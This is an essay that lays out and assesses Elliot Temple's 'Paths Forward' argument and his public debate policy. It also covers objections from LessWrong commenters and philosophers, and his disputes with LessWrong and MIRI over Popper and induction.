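# Elliot Temple's "Paths Forward" argument and his public debate policy

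## The argument that intellectuals should be correctable by strangers

"Paths Forward" is the philosopher Elliot Temple's name for an argument about intellectual responsibility and a method of acting on it. Temple thinks that people who publish their opinions should give others a reliable way to correct their errors, which he calls a path forward. Someone who knows you are wrong and is willing to say so can use it to get the error corrected, even if you have never heard of them and have a poor first impression of them.

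Temple works outside universities. In *Fallible Ideas Newsletter*, Temple (2016) says that he read *The Fabric of Reality* by David Deutsch, a physicist who pioneered quantum computing, then joined an email group on parenting and philosophy that grew out of Deutsch's ideas, and lost every major argument with Deutsch for about five years. He later helped edit Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He put his early essays on a site called Fallible Ideas and now writes at Critical Fallibilism, where Ghost's *Critical Fallibilism* listing includes three of his articles from April 2026. He has since come to disagree with Deutsch on many subjects, but not on the philosophy of knowledge he learned from him.

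That philosophy comes from Karl Popper, who held that any belief may be mistaken and that nothing guarantees we will notice, a view called fallibilism. Critical rationalism is his account of how knowledge grows despite this, which is that people guess and then criticise the guesses. Quillette's *In Celebration of Errors* (2019) shows the cycle in a diagram. Someone meets a problem, proposes several solutions, criticises them until one is left, applies it, and runs into new problems. No step involves gathering support for a theory. Popper denied that we create knowledge by induction, which means inferring general or future truths from observed cases. Many philosophers and scientists disagree with him on this.

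Temple's own version, Critical Fallibilism, is stricter than Popper's. In it, an idea is either refuted or not, and there are no degrees of support. In *A Plan for Making Progress: Debate Policies*, he writes that weighing arguments or evidence, like induction, doesn't work.

The Paths Forward argument depends on much less than this. Someone who thinks in probabilities has the same problem as Temple. If they hold a hundred beliefs at 95% confidence each, they should expect about five to be false without knowing which.

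### The argument, premise by premise

Temple was calling the argument "Paths Forward" by November 2017, when commenters on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, were complaining about it beneath *Open Letter to MIRI + Tons of Interesting Discussion* (2017), which he posted as curi. On 3 April 2018 he sent his mailing list a rewrite, *Paths Forward draft* (Temple, 2018), which was new except for its first section.

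The rewritten essay, Temple's *Paths Forward* (2018), opens with the question "If I'm mistaken about this idea, how will I find out?" Temple then narrows the question to mistakes that somebody else already understands and would gladly explain. He calls staying wrong in that situation an "avoidable" failure, but he doesn't blame anyone for missing what nobody knows.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

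1. People make mistakes without noticing them.
2. Sometimes another person knows the correction and would share it.
3. Your judgement about which critics deserve attention can itself be mistaken.
4. You can afford a route to correction that doesn't rest on that judgement.
5. So you should have one, at least for beliefs where being wrong would do harm.

The qualification about harm matters to the argument. Temple's second question in the essay is what the consequences of a mistake would be, and without some answer to it, people have no reason to spend time making their opinions correctable, such as their opinions on jazz.

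Almost nobody disputes that people make mistakes without knowing it, but the argument depends on such mistakes being common, not just possible. Temple says they are common. In the 2018 draft he added that a great many of today's ideas will look mistaken in a million years. Alan Forrester, a member of the list, objected that improvements we can't yet make give us no guidance now and give people an excuse not to make the ones they can. He was right, and the argument is better without that claim.

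Whether other people will share what they know is a harder question, and the best evidence against relying on it comes from Temple himself. His 2026 essay *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More* describes how he used to interpret silence on a forum for critical discussion. If he wrote "sexism is rare" and a dozen active members with thousands of hours of work experience did not object, he concluded that none of them had seen blatant sexism at work. He now thinks they often had the evidence and did not share it. He was also open to correction on nutrition for years, but nobody corrected him, and he changed his mind only after finding some little-known books and papers on his own. He had dismissed *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, because he trusted its critics, and he corrected that mistake by reading the book.

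These cases are consistent with the premise, which is only about what sometimes happens, but they reduce the benefit of being open to criticism. They also mean that someone who has invited debate for ten years without anyone accepting can't conclude from this that his ideas are sound. Temple also came to think that the leaders of a school of thought often don't know the best arguments on their own side, so a critic who does turn up may not bring the strongest criticism. He concludes that debate is still a good method but less effective than he had believed.

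The argument depends mainly on the fallibility of our judgement about critics. Most people ignore critics who seem ignorant or rude or belong to the wrong camp, and if that filter is biased, it will exclude the same kind of critic every time. Using the filter more won't reveal the bias, because the evidence of it is in the criticism they never read. Temple's advice in *Paths Forward vs. Closed and Certain* on which ideas to consider is "Don't fully control that." He recommends choosing most of them yourself, but letting other people choose some and picking a few at random. A tax office does much the same thing, for the same reason, when it audits a small random sample of returns as well as the ones it finds suspicious.

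LessWrong commenter ChristianKl replied to Temple that thousands of philosophers could ask him the same question, and that it made more sense to listen to those most likely to have something useful to say than to those trying hardest to be heard. This is hard to fault as advice about where most of one's attention should go, but it is not an argument against the random sample.

Whether anyone can afford such a route depends on what it consists of.

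### What the method asks for

Temple advises intellectuals to put their ideas in writing as they learn them. For each belief, they should find a text that expresses it to their satisfaction, or write one if none exists. Less than half of this library should explain their positions. The rest should answer likely questions and criticisms, and criticise rival views. They should also publish a way to reach them. When a criticism arrives, they can send the critic to the passage that deals with it, and do new work only if the critic has made a new point.

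Suppose an economist argues in public that rent control reduces the supply of housing. A stranger writes to him that a city she knows has had rent control for years and is full of building sites. If he has already written about exemptions for new buildings, he replies with a link to that section and two sentences of what Temple calls "bridging material", which connect a general answer to a particular question. He can reuse those sentences when someone else brings up the same city. If he has never thought about exemptions, he has learned something by reading one email.

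A rule about responsibility keeps this from being a brush-off. Temple wants you to treat a reference as if you had pasted its whole text into the conversation and signed it today. If the text is wrong, you were wrong, and you can't blame its author. You may use Popper's arguments against induction instead of writing your own, but you have to learn them first. In *A Plan for Making Progress*, Temple complains about people who refer vaguely to "lots of essays that refute Popper" but won't name one whose errors they would take responsibility for.

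The essay suggests other ways to save time. A critic who cites an entire book should say which part matters and why. When someone makes one bad argument after another, the intellectual answers about three of them and then criticises the pattern. Popular writers can rely on a forum where their readers answer routine questions, or hire an assistant.

With all of these methods, the intellectuals whose judgement we had reason to doubt still decide whether a criticism is new, whether the linked section answers it, and whether the last four arguments form a pattern. If they are biased, they can treat a new objection as one they have already answered as easily as they can ignore it. The methods don't remove this bias, but they let other people see it, because the answer is given in public, where the critic can point out that it doesn't fit.

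### Some route, or an answer for everyone

Temple makes a weak claim, that a stranger with a correction must have some way to get through even when you have misjudged them, and a strong claim, that every criticism gets an answer. In the essay, he leans toward the strong claim when he writes that a good library lets you engage with anyone who thinks you've made a mistake. He was blunter on LessWrong, where he said that all challenges must be addressed because any one you ignore might be correct.

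That reasoning proves too much, because any unread book might also be correct, and Temple concedes in the essay that there are too many ideas to read, let alone discuss. He makes only the weak claim in *Paths Forward vs. Closed and Certain*, where he considers what he would do with a hundred times as many questions. He says he would answer a few picked at random, a few picked by people he respects, and whichever won a regular vote. Most would go unanswered, and he doesn't regard this as a breach of his principles.

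The premises above support only the weak claim. In much of the dispute over Paths Forward, critics have attacked the strong claim while Temple defended the weak one, or the reverse.

### Cost and cranks

gjm, a LessWrong regular who argued with Temple in 2017, went for the strong claim. He had read the essay as it then stood and found two suggestions for coping with limited time: point critics to existing answers, and let like-minded people on a forum reply for you. He didn't think these came near to making a reply to every criticism affordable. He expected the policy to reward obsessive cranks, who have nothing better to do than argue for their pet theories, to encourage other people to behave like them, and to make everyone who adopted it spend more time arguing on the internet, of which he thought he did too much already. To the point that an ignored critic might be right, he answered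 that no procedure guarantees you won't stay wrong, so the lack of a guarantee is a weak reason for adopting this one.

Temple replies to the objection about time that stored answers make repeated criticism quick to address, and that people who plead lack of time are typically making an excuse. He accepts that some concerns about time are valid, but is annoyed that people conclude the approach can't work before they've tried to make it work or asked how he does it.

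Temple has a good case on repeated criticism. A public figure hears the same dozen objections for years, so a page that answers them saves more effort than it takes to write. But there is no limit to the number of new mistaken objections, and a crank with his own theory will raise some that nobody has answered yet. Temple expects new ideas to arrive "at a manageable rate", but he gives no figures, and his own experience is that of a writer with a small following. Even that experience isn't wholly encouraging. He has written that he used to give people who argued badly repeated chances, up to six or more, and that it took too much effort. He now has a written debate policy with conditions of entry, and in *Debate Policy* he keeps Paths Forward alongside it as another safeguard against his own misjudgement.

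Building the library also takes work. One reader of the 2018 draft, who signed as PAS, told Temple that most people find it hard enough to learn things, and that writing everything down as well would be a lot of extra work for anyone who wasn't a public intellectual. He added that he rarely found even a section of a book he could endorse wholeheartedly. People who publish for a living have already done much of the writing, so this objection mainly limits who the argument applies to.

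A week after the draft went out, another member of the list, writing as anonymous FI (2018), said in *Afraid to adopt Paths Forward* that he was afraid of losing control of his time. He feared getting trapped in stressful discussions and having to follow people who could argue better than he could. Temple answered that he could always decline, provided he said why and exposed the reason to criticism. When the member worried that he couldn't put all his reasons into words, Temple replied that he could say so. The member could say that a discussion would take too long, or that he had a preference he had failed to explain and would go on acting on it for now.

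This is humane advice, and the member found it friendlier than he'd expected. But he noticed that if he refused without some plan to revisit the matter, he might stay stuck for good. After Temple's reassurances, his remaining obligation seems to be to say so openly when he turns a critic away, and not to make the refusal permanent. That is reasonable, and much less demanding than answering everybody.

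### What a genius is worth

Temple argues that time spent on critics is worthwhile even if most of them are hopeless. Writing for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), he claimed that an hour with someone who is probably an idiot but has a 10% chance of being a genius can be worth more than an hour with someone reliably above average. He compared this to venture capital, where investors expect to lose money on most companies and make it back on one. He added that the genius and the idiot may look alike to the person they criticize, since both seem badly wrong.

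To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an hour with the reliably above-average person is worth 10 points, an hour with a genius 200, and an hour with a crank minus 5. If the stranger has a 10% chance of being a genius and is otherwise a crank, an hour with the stranger is worth 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 5, or 15.5 points. With these values, Temple is right to prefer the stranger as long as the chance of genius is above about 7%.

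The 10%, though, has to describe the people who actually write to you. Suppose that one in ten of the people who disagree with you is a genius and the rest are cranks, but that cranks are likelier to get in touch, having more time and fewer doubts. The same points then give:

| How much likelier a crank is to write | Chance that a given writer is a genius | Value of an hour with that writer |
|---|---|---|
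| Equally likely | 10% | 15.5 |
| Twice as likely | 5.3% | 5.8 |
| Five times | 2.2% | −0.5 |
| Ten times | 1.1% | −2.7 |

If cranks are only about 1.4 times as keen as geniuses, the reliable person becomes the better use of the hour. This is a numerical version of gjm's objection. A policy of answering everyone also changes who comes, so the table's bottom rows may describe the policy's results better than the top row does.

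Temple could reply that 200 is too low. If a genius is put at 2,000, even the last row comes out at about 17 points. But nobody knows the right figure, and an argument whose conclusion depends on a number you choose yourself won't persuade anyone who started out disagreeing. His own remarks about critics don't help him much. In *Paths Forward vs. Closed and Certain* he says that most criticism is low value, and that critics who know more than you usually know only a bit more, in a form that takes more effort to adapt to your purposes than it's worth.

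His better reply is to stop spending an hour on each crank. Suppose each of the 91 letters in the worst case above, one from a genius and 90 from cranks, gets two minutes and a link. The cranks now take three hours, which loses 15 points. If the link puts the genius off half the time, he brings 100 points on average instead of 200. The net gain is 85 points for about three and a half hours' work, which easily beats the reliable companion. But if a fifth of the cranks won't accept the link as an answer and take up an hour each, they lose another 90 points and the total falls to minus 5. The result therefore depends mostly on whether you can end bad discussions quickly without also losing the good ones, and much less on how brilliant the occasional genius is. That favours short replies and conditions of entry, and it counts heavily against the strong claim.

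### Fantl on closed minds

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl also argues against hearing everyone out in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), but for reasons unrelated to the time it takes. The book is not a reply to Temple, and it concerns a person's attitude toward an argument, whereas Temple's subject is a public procedure.

Fantl says that to be open-minded toward a counterargument, you must be willing to lose confidence in your belief if you spend time on the argument, find each step compelling and can't locate a flaw. He thinks you shouldn't be willing to do this when you know the argument is misleading, and you can know that without knowing where it goes wrong. For example, many people who see a slick algebraic proof that 1 equals 2 can't find the hidden division by zero, but they are right to keep rejecting the conclusion. Fantl also thinks that engaging with an argument when your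 mind is made up can be manipulative or useless, so sometimes you shouldn't engage at all.

Temple would probably ask how you can tell knowing from feeling sure. Fantl's permission covers only people who do know, but someone who holds a false belief with the same confidence will use it too, and Paths Forward is meant for that person. Fantl points out a danger that Temple's essay doesn't discuss, which is that a clever opponent can talk someone out of a true belief. The anonymous member of Temple's list had this danger in mind when he wrote that he was afraid of following people who argued better than he did. Temple told him that he could keep acting on a concern he couldn't put into words, which is close to what Fantl defends.

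## How Temple's debate policy works and what it has achieved

Under Paths Forward, an intellectual still decides when he has properly answered a critic. Temple limits this discretion in his own case with a public debate policy, which states which debates he will accept and on what terms. He promises to debate anyone who meets the terms, even if he thinks they have nothing to offer.

### Why he writes the rules down

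Temple borrows his argument for written policies from political philosophy. Officials have to apply laws written by legislators instead of doing whatever seems fair to them, because even officials who try hard to be fair can be biased without knowing it. When an official gives a wrong ruling, people who have read the law can tell. Temple thinks we should restrain ourselves in the same way, with written rules adopted in advance to limit our own bias. He calls such a rule a "rationality policy", and his debate policy is one example.

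Another of his examples is writing at least 5,000 words of notes for every five books you read. You can also read one article a week from a rival camp and post the link on a public list. Both rules include something you can count, because it's harder to fool yourself about whether you wrote 5,000 words than about whether you read with an open mind. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, influenced him a little here by advising people to spend five minutes by an actual clock looking for alternatives.

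Temple has a good argument for keeping such rules without exception. Someone who keeps a rule 99% of the time would be reliable if the exceptions were random, but people make exceptions when they badly want to, which is when bias is most likely. An intellectual who debates every critic except the one who infuriates him may have skipped the only one whose criticism mattered. If a rule causes trouble, Temple says to follow it this time, wait a week, and then consider changing it. He also wants policies to stay stable for years, since a critic might spend months preparing to meet the conditions.

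The comparison with law is weaker on enforcement. Someone wronged by an official can go to a court that the official doesn't run, whereas Temple both writes and interprets the policy that restrains him. The penalty he expects for breaking it is damage to his reputation, and how much that would hurt depends on how many people are watching. Still, critics can point to a broken public promise much more easily than to a private failure of open-mindedness.

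### The terms

In the version online in January 2026, Temple asks a challenger to do the following:

- Choose one name and keep it for the whole debate.
- Link to a website under that name with at least 20 articles, totalling at least 20,000 words.
- State that, in their honest and considered opinion, they have skill and knowledge about the topic and something important to say.
- Give their word of honour to continue until the two agree, the challenger states a chain of at least five impasses, or Temple states a chain of at least three.

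The debate takes place in written English, on Temple's forum or one with equivalent features, and nobody has to be online at a set time. Two days is the normal time for a reply, but there is no firm deadline. A challenger can request only one debate at a time. If they concede, Temple will debate them again, but he first wants to work out why they made the mistake, because he thinks errors usually come from a systematic problem that affects other beliefs too. If he ended the debate with a chain of impasses, they have to address those impasses before another debate, unless he makes an exception.

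Temple requires the articles to filter out people who have never finished an intellectual project, to see what a challenger is like, and to make it hard for someone to come back under a new name. Books and academic papers also count. He doesn't guarantee that he'll accept videos or podcasts, because a written debate with someone who doesn't write is likely to go badly.

### How an impasse chain ends a debate

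An impasse is a statement of why a debate is stuck. Once someone states one, the debaters put the original topic aside and try to resolve the impasse. If that attempt gets stuck too, the next impasse is about the attempt, and so on.

Suppose Ruth and Sam are debating whether homework helps young children. Ruth cites a study that found no benefit, and Sam answers three times with stories about his own children. Ruth states an impasse, saying she can't go on until he tells her what is wrong with the study. They then discuss whether family stories can answer a study, and Sam tells her a story about his nephew. Ruth states a second impasse, that Sam has answered her complaint about anecdotes with another anecdote. Sam says she is being rude, and Ruth states a third impasse because he hasn't replied to the second.

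Sam could have broken the chain at any point, for instance by showing that the study covered only teenagers, and they would have gone back to discussing homework. Three faults in his original arguments wouldn't have made a chain if Ruth had simply listed them, because the second and third impasses each have to come from a failed attempt to fix the one before.

Temple could leave the debate at this point, but Ruth, as a challenger, would need two more impasses. Temple says he will commonly go to five himself but guarantees only three to protect his time. This is an odd concession because the policy is meant to guard against his bias, yet it lets him leave more easily than his challengers.

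Temple expects the issues to get simpler as a chain grows, so if only one person is being unreasonable, readers can usually see who it is by the fifth impasse. He admits that a debate between two people of similar skill may end unclearly. He also accepts that an impasse exists whenever someone thinks it does, even if it consists of that person's misconception. A biased debater can therefore declare three bad impasses as easily as three good ones. But the debater must give three written reasons and hear replies to the first two before leaving, which gives readers far more to judge by than silence would.

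Temple once suggested that LessWrong adopt endings like this for serious discussions, and a lighter rule for ordinary ones, under which people explain why they are leaving and then read one reply. One reader, remizidae, wouldn't join any debate where leaving meant following rigid rules or losing reputation, and asked why being busy wasn't a good enough excuse. Temple thinks that "I'm busy" is usually code for a low opinion of the other person's messages. Another reader said that people stop replying for plenty of innocent reasons, and that others could notice and point out if someone habitually left when losing. That is probably enough for a forum where the same people talk every week, but it doesn't help a stranger who gets one chance with a well-known author.

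### Declining a topic

Temple can turn down a debate if the topic doesn't interest him, but he then gives up the right to make claims about it that contradict the challenger's position.

Declining a debate restricts Temple more when he has more to say about the topic. He can decline to debate the best way to prune roses and lose nothing. But if he declined to debate someone who defends induction, he would have to stop criticising it, and he could hardly go on writing about his own philosophy. He took a similar position on astrology in *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More*, although nobody had challenged him on it. He has never read a book in favour of astrology and doesn't plan to research it, so he thinks he generally shouldn't use it as an example to attack.

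The clause helps his readers more than it helps him, because if he declines a debate and is wrong, he stops spreading the mistake but goes on believing it. It doesn't cover essays he has already published. It also gives a stubborn challenger some leverage. For example, a flat-earther with 20 articles could make Temple choose between a long debate and never again writing that the earth is round.

### How a promise to debate can save time

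Temple says that his standing offer to debate strangers saves him time. As an illustration, he supposes that he is right 99% of the time when he judges that someone is making bad arguments. He used to keep talking because of the other 1%. Now he can stop replying, with no explanation or just a link to the policy, because a critic he has misjudged can invoke it. He has also found that the people he thought unserious don't want to agree to formal rules, so he doesn't have to debate them.

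This saves time for someone who finds it as hard to leave discussions as Temple did. He concedes that people who already leave whenever they like might spend more time debating if they had a policy, though he thinks they would benefit from it.

The safeguard also depends on misjudged critics coming back. If Temple drops 200 discussions with his supposed accuracy, he is wrong about two of them. The policy helps those two critics only if they know about it, meet its conditions, and still want to ask for a debate after he stops answering them. He takes people's reluctance to accept formal rules as a sign that the conditions are working, but a critic with a good point might be just as reluctant because a full-time job leaves little time for debate.

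Temple keeps Paths Forward as a second safeguard in case the debate policy has a flaw. Critics can use it only if the policy is failing in some way. It protects his time less, but it is more likely to let through a correction that the policy's stricter rules would block. He wants the safeguards to differ so that they don't all share the same flaw. He will also discuss the debate policy, debate methods and Paths Forward under ordinary conversational rules. This is sensible, since someone who thinks impasse chains are unfair shouldn't have to accept them to say so.

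### Whether 20 articles is too many

Corentin Biteau, an Effective Altruism Forum member who later agreed to debate Temple, told him that requiring 20 articles was a very high bar and left him few people to talk to. Temple replied that he had never rejected a request because someone had fewer than 20. With that requirement, he is comfortable guaranteeing a debate to anyone in the general public, including people he dislikes and would prefer to ignore, and he thinks anyone who cares enough can meet it. On his LessWrong profile, Temple makes a looser offer that doesn't mention articles. He says he will put major effort into resolving a disagreement if someone explicitly asks him to.

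So Temple is more approachable than his terms suggest. But he decides whom to excuse from them, and he is least likely to excuse critics he has wrongly dismissed, the people the policy is meant for. They can count on a debate only if they have written the full 20,000 words, which takes forty hours at 500 finished words an hour. A blogger will already have written that much, but a nurse who knows that he has a fact about hospitals wrong probably won't have, and the requirement doesn't measure how well she knows hospitals.

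### What the policy has achieved

By Temple's own account, the policy hasn't made him spend more time debating, and nobody has abused it. He doesn't say how many debates it has led to or give an example of a belief he gave up because of one. He warns readers who aren't famous that others may not use their debate policies very often. If few people have used his, the lack of abuse isn't surprising, and we can't tell how well the rules would work with a determined crank or a very good critic.

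In *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More*, Temple is more pessimistic about debate in general. He found that people had kept contrary evidence to themselves and that productive debate was scarce. He couldn't get a productive debate about *Silent Spring* when he thought it was a bad book, and he still can't now that he likes it. He concludes that a refusal to debate shouldn't count against one side of a dispute when the other side refuses too. After changing his mind on several subjects, he saw other people resist much of the information that had persuaded him. He infers that some of them had probably come across it earlier and dismissed it without telling him. He also thinks that people with moderate or uncertain views often avoid talking in public because both sides may hate them for it.

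Temple's remedy is mostly to search harder. If you ask people on the other side for their best books, they might name twenty and not know which one is good. He suggests following citations back from one work to the next, though he adds that a lot of good work never gets cited.

The debate policy helps only critics who are willing to speak up, so it is a serious problem that people with contrary evidence stayed silent. They did so even though a short forum post would have been enough, and the policy requires far more. It also doesn't suit the kind of evidence they had. Someone who has seen one revealing incident at work has no theory to defend through a chain of five impasses. Temple eventually found a lot of this kind of evidence on Reddit and TikTok, from people who weren't debating him. Anyone who needs such evidence would do better to look for it, or to ask for it in a way that makes answering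 easy.

### Debate or collaboration

In a comment on *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More*, the LessWrong reader TristanTrim suggested relying on discourse instead of debate. TristanTrim said that discourse changes more minds, citing Damon Centola's book *Change*, and that more people should stand up for "collaborative truth seeking". Temple replied that it is useful for two people to find a contradiction, know that at least one of them is wrong, and discuss it critically. TristanTrim thought that knowing even that much takes a lot of work, because both people may be right and just using words differently. In TristanTrim's view, once they have explained how they see the world, agreed on terms and looked at the evidence, they have already done the useful part, and calling it a debate doesn't add much.

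Temple then wrote an essay defending debate. He likes collaboration too, but thinks debate takes less time because its goal is narrower. Two busy people from different cultures can try to settle one contradiction without first understanding each other thoroughly, or even getting on. He admits that debate needs more organisation. He thinks unstructured debate often does harm, while unstructured collaboration is mildly good. His main argument is that being open to debate lets any critic correct a public intellectual, who could otherwise easily stay wrong for his whole career, even if he collaborated with others.

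This is a good argument for giving strangers access, but Temple's written guarantee does that, and he could just as well guarantee them a collaborative discussion. Unlike such a discussion, a debate lets the critic insist on the point of disagreement when the intellectual would prefer to talk about something else.

TristanTrim answered that debaters have an incentive to represent their own claims, when everyone should be pointing out flaws wherever they see them. Temple agreed that it's better if people criticise their own side, but said debate can be productive without it. He had written earlier that most people don't want to engage with the best debaters because they'll have a bad time, and that some of those people have important knowledge they end up not sharing. This supports TristanTrim more than Temple acknowledged in the exchange. A friendlier kind of discussion might have brought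 Temple some of the evidence he missed, though neither of them offered a test of this.

### How a debate could reach a conclusion

Temple believes that debates can end in agreement fairly quickly if people use decisive arguments. A decisive argument is a criticism that refutes an idea if the criticism is correct. Suppose an engineer claims that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes. A calculation that one of its beams fails at 30 tonnes is decisive, because if the calculation is right, the claim is false. The calculation may be wrong, but the two sides know what to check. The fact that the builder's last bridge cracked only counts against the claim, so the engineer can admit it and still maintain the claim. People who trade such points can argue indefinitely, each saying that their own points weigh more.

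Temple recommends using a tree diagram to keep track of a debate. In its strict form, every reply in the tree is a decisive refutation of the entry above it. Each debater adds arguments in their own words when they feel ready, and nobody can edit or remove an entry unless everyone agrees. Readers can see which ideas have a refutation that nobody has answered.

The blogger Scott Alexander is sceptical of projects like this. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), he says he has seen a dozen attempts to fix debate fail, and he always turns such projects down when they apply for his grants. One of his reasons is that real debates almost never correspond to arguments anyone could map. The bridge is an easy case for Temple. Ruth and Sam probably also disagree about what childhood should be like and which researchers to trust, and it would take a lot of work to turn that into a tree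 of refutations. To support his claim about quick conclusions, Temple needs examples of hard disputes that reached them.

He acknowledges that even if decisive arguments make debates more productive, this doesn't show that his theory of knowledge is true. People who reject the theory can still use the method. *Prerequisites of Debate*, an entry in an online dictionary of Critical Fallibilism, summarizes the essay *The Prerequisites of Debate*, which Ghost dates to 6 April 2026. According to the entry, someone who reasons in probabilities should make a definite claim, such as that something is at least 80% likely, and justify that claim.

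The entry lists three conditions for a productive debate. At least one participant must know what a good debate looks like and be able to moderate it. The participants must care about the topic and want to reach a conclusion. Each must already know how to win if the opponent stays silent, which means having conclusive arguments, not just a list of points in their favour. *Prerequisites of Debate* presents the debate policies largely as a way to secure these conditions.

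The last condition would prevent a lot of wasted argument, but it also turns away people who know something they can't yet argue for. A critic who has found an error in the beam calculation can meet it, but a lorry driver who has crossed the bridge for twenty years and feels that it has started to move differently can't, even though he may be right. Temple has written that it's a tragedy when people dismiss knowledge like this because the person who has it can't put it into words. He says he has techniques for bringing intuitions into a debate, but the driver would still need 20 articles before he could count on a debate.

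## Temple's demand for answers from LessWrong and MIRI

Temple most wanted a debate with the people at LessWrong. Many of its regulars are Bayesians, who assign each belief a probability and adjust it as evidence comes in. Temple thinks Popper showed that nobody learns this way, so he saw the forum's members as intelligent people who remained wrong even though someone was available to correct them. He tried to settle the matter there in 2011, 2017 and 2020.

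### The 2011 posts

gjm, who argued with Temple about the cost of Paths Forward, also gave an account of the first attempt. Temple had written only three comments on the site before April 2011. He then put up five long posts in five days, and readers' votes left them at −1, −1, −1, −22 and −38. (A notice under *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?* lists six posts from that month.) As the scores fell, more and more commenters told him that he was repeating the same mistakes without listening, and asked him to stop.

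The post at −38 was called "The Conjunction Fallacy Does Not Exist". The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda, and many judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to gjm, Temple attacked a claim nobody believes, that people make this mistake about every pair of statements. A pair that people judge correctly would refute that claim, but it wouldn't change the Linda result.

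Yudkowsky removed the post. Temple later wrote that Yudkowsky had shown he would rather take administrative action to prevent a discussion than speak to the issues. gjm thought this gave entirely the wrong impression. He found it more plausible that Yudkowsky, like several commenters, expected further discussion to waste people's time. But gjm also thought the removal was a bad decision, and that Yudkowsky had been too heavy-handed as a moderator on other occasions.

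In both readings, Yudkowsky used a moderator's powers when he could have replied. The readings differ only about his motive, which both men were guessing at. If gjm is right about the post, one sentence would have been enough to correct it.

### Whether anyone answers for LessWrong

Temple came back in the autumn of 2017. The list of curi's posts shows six between 31 October and 22 November. In *Less Wrong Lacks Representatives and Paths Forward* (8 November), he complained that nobody speaks for LessWrong as a school of thought and takes responsibility for answering its critics. He asked how LessWrong would find out if it was wrong about something major, for instance because Popper had refuted induction. He reasoned that representatives who surveyed rival ideas would already have answered critical rationalism, since it is well known and plainly contradicts what most people there believe.

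Lumifer, another regular, summarized the post as "Take me to your leader!" gjm replied at more length that there is no pope of LessWrong, just as there is no pope of science or of Big Bang cosmology. He wrote that movements with a fixed doctrine and an official defender are mostly religions and political parties, which have a poor record of telling truth from error. He didn't think LessWrong was something that could be true or false, though he expected plenty of members to endorse the weaker claim that most of the ideas in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, are pretty good.

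gjm also had an answer to the question of how LessWrong would discover a mistake. Someone active on the forum would learn of the problem and post about it, and people would argue. After a few rounds, either most of them would come round or the ones who had would go off and form their own community. In his view Temple had already tried this in 2011, when readers looked at his ideas, weren't impressed and voted them down. Temple objected that downvotes aren't arguments. gjm said he had never claimed they were. He called them assessments, and pointed out that the posts had received comments as well.

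gjm's procedure works best for people whom the forum already trusts, and the Paths Forward argument is about the critic whom nobody trusts yet. Still, a stranger could post on LessWrong without anyone's permission, and Temple's complaint that it had no way to hear him drew 86 comments.

Temple then asked for less. He said someone could speak for something smaller than LessWrong, such as Bayesian epistemology, or take responsibility for their own body of ideas, which he called "gjm-LW" or "lumifer-LW". The point about popes doesn't apply to this request, or to the Sequences, since they have an author. gjm replied that he and Lumifer had been answering a lot of Temple's questions, but that they didn't accept "responsibility" if it meant a limitless obligation to answer every criticism. By then gjm was doing most of what Temple had asked for, and Temple's argument doesn't support the limitless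 obligation he refused.

### The letter and why induction mattered

Two weeks later Temple published an open letter to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI-risk organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. On 22 November he linked to it in a LessWrong post, which ended at −12 points with 162 comments. A blogger quoted part of the letter in *running communities based on ideas* (2020). In that part, Temple asks how someone who knows of a mistake can tell the people making it and get one of them to take responsibility for dealing with it and any follow-up points. He asks whether there is any public writing that someone will take responsibility for being correct. He also complains that people at LessWrong say "read the sequences" but won't answer questions about them or publish fixes.

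MIRI was a reasonable target for Temple's demand. His argument applies to beliefs that would do harm if they were false, and MIRI raises money to prevent a catastrophe, so its mistakes would matter.

The mistake he had in mind was induction. Any set of observations fits infinitely many theories. Every sunrise so far fits the theory that the sun rises daily, but also the theory that it rises daily until 2050 and then stops. You can't decide which to believe from observations alone. One formal remedy, Solomonoff induction, favours theories that a shorter computer program can express. Temple objects that a shorter program doesn't make a theory truer, and that anyone who adopts the rule needs some other way of reasoning to argue for it, which they seldom describe.

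This matters to MIRI if its researchers describe ideal reasoning in inductive terms. In the thread, JenniferRM, a LessWrong member who had donated to MIRI, mentioned one such model, MIRI's "Garrabrant Inductor". If Temple is right, a machine that thinks can't work by induction, and a theory of safe AI that assumes otherwise is about the wrong kind of machine. A supporter posting as Fallibilist went further, saying that AIs would have to learn as people do, by guessing and criticism. He said they would start out with our culture and need parenting, and couldn't rise to a higher level than ours because there isn't one. In *Interesting Article*, a post on Temple's discussion group, a member described AI researchers as partly hostile to Popper and Deutsch and partly ignorant of them, and said they were pursuing inductivist approaches.

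Temple told LessWrong readers that the programs of the time didn't learn, because the coders created the knowledge and the machine did the grunt work. That claim is hard to make about the systems of late 2026, which have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A follower of Popper could reply that training works by guessing and correcting errors, so these systems succeed without induction. This dispute doesn't affect whether MIRI owed Temple a reply in 2017.

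### What the commenters objected to

The highest-scoring comment under Temple's letter, at 27 points, came from jimrandomh. He didn't object to Temple raising the topic where MIRI's people spend time. But he thought Temple was trying to create a social obligation for a small group to read ten thousand words of his writing and write a few thousand in response, and he expected this to be "a massive unproductive time sink". Temple replied by asking how LessWrong would stop being wrong if Temple, Popper and Deutsch were right.

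jimrandomh had a good case against the debate Temple was hoping for. His case against the questions in the letter is weaker, because MIRI could have answered those in a few lines by giving an address for criticism and naming a paper on reasoning that it stood behind.

ChristianKl wanted to choose for himself which philosophers to read. He said he liked Barry Smith, whose work on classifying knowledge affects practical decisions, and planned to read more of Judea Pearl, who developed a theory of causation. When Temple asked for references and for someone to take responsibility for them, Ilya Shpitser, a former doctoral student of Pearl's, suggested a book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines but refused to do any further work on Temple's behalf. Temple dismissed the book as not even philosophy, but it bore directly on the dispute. It is about inferring causes from statistical data, and someone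 who says that induction has never been done should be able to explain what the book's readers are doing.

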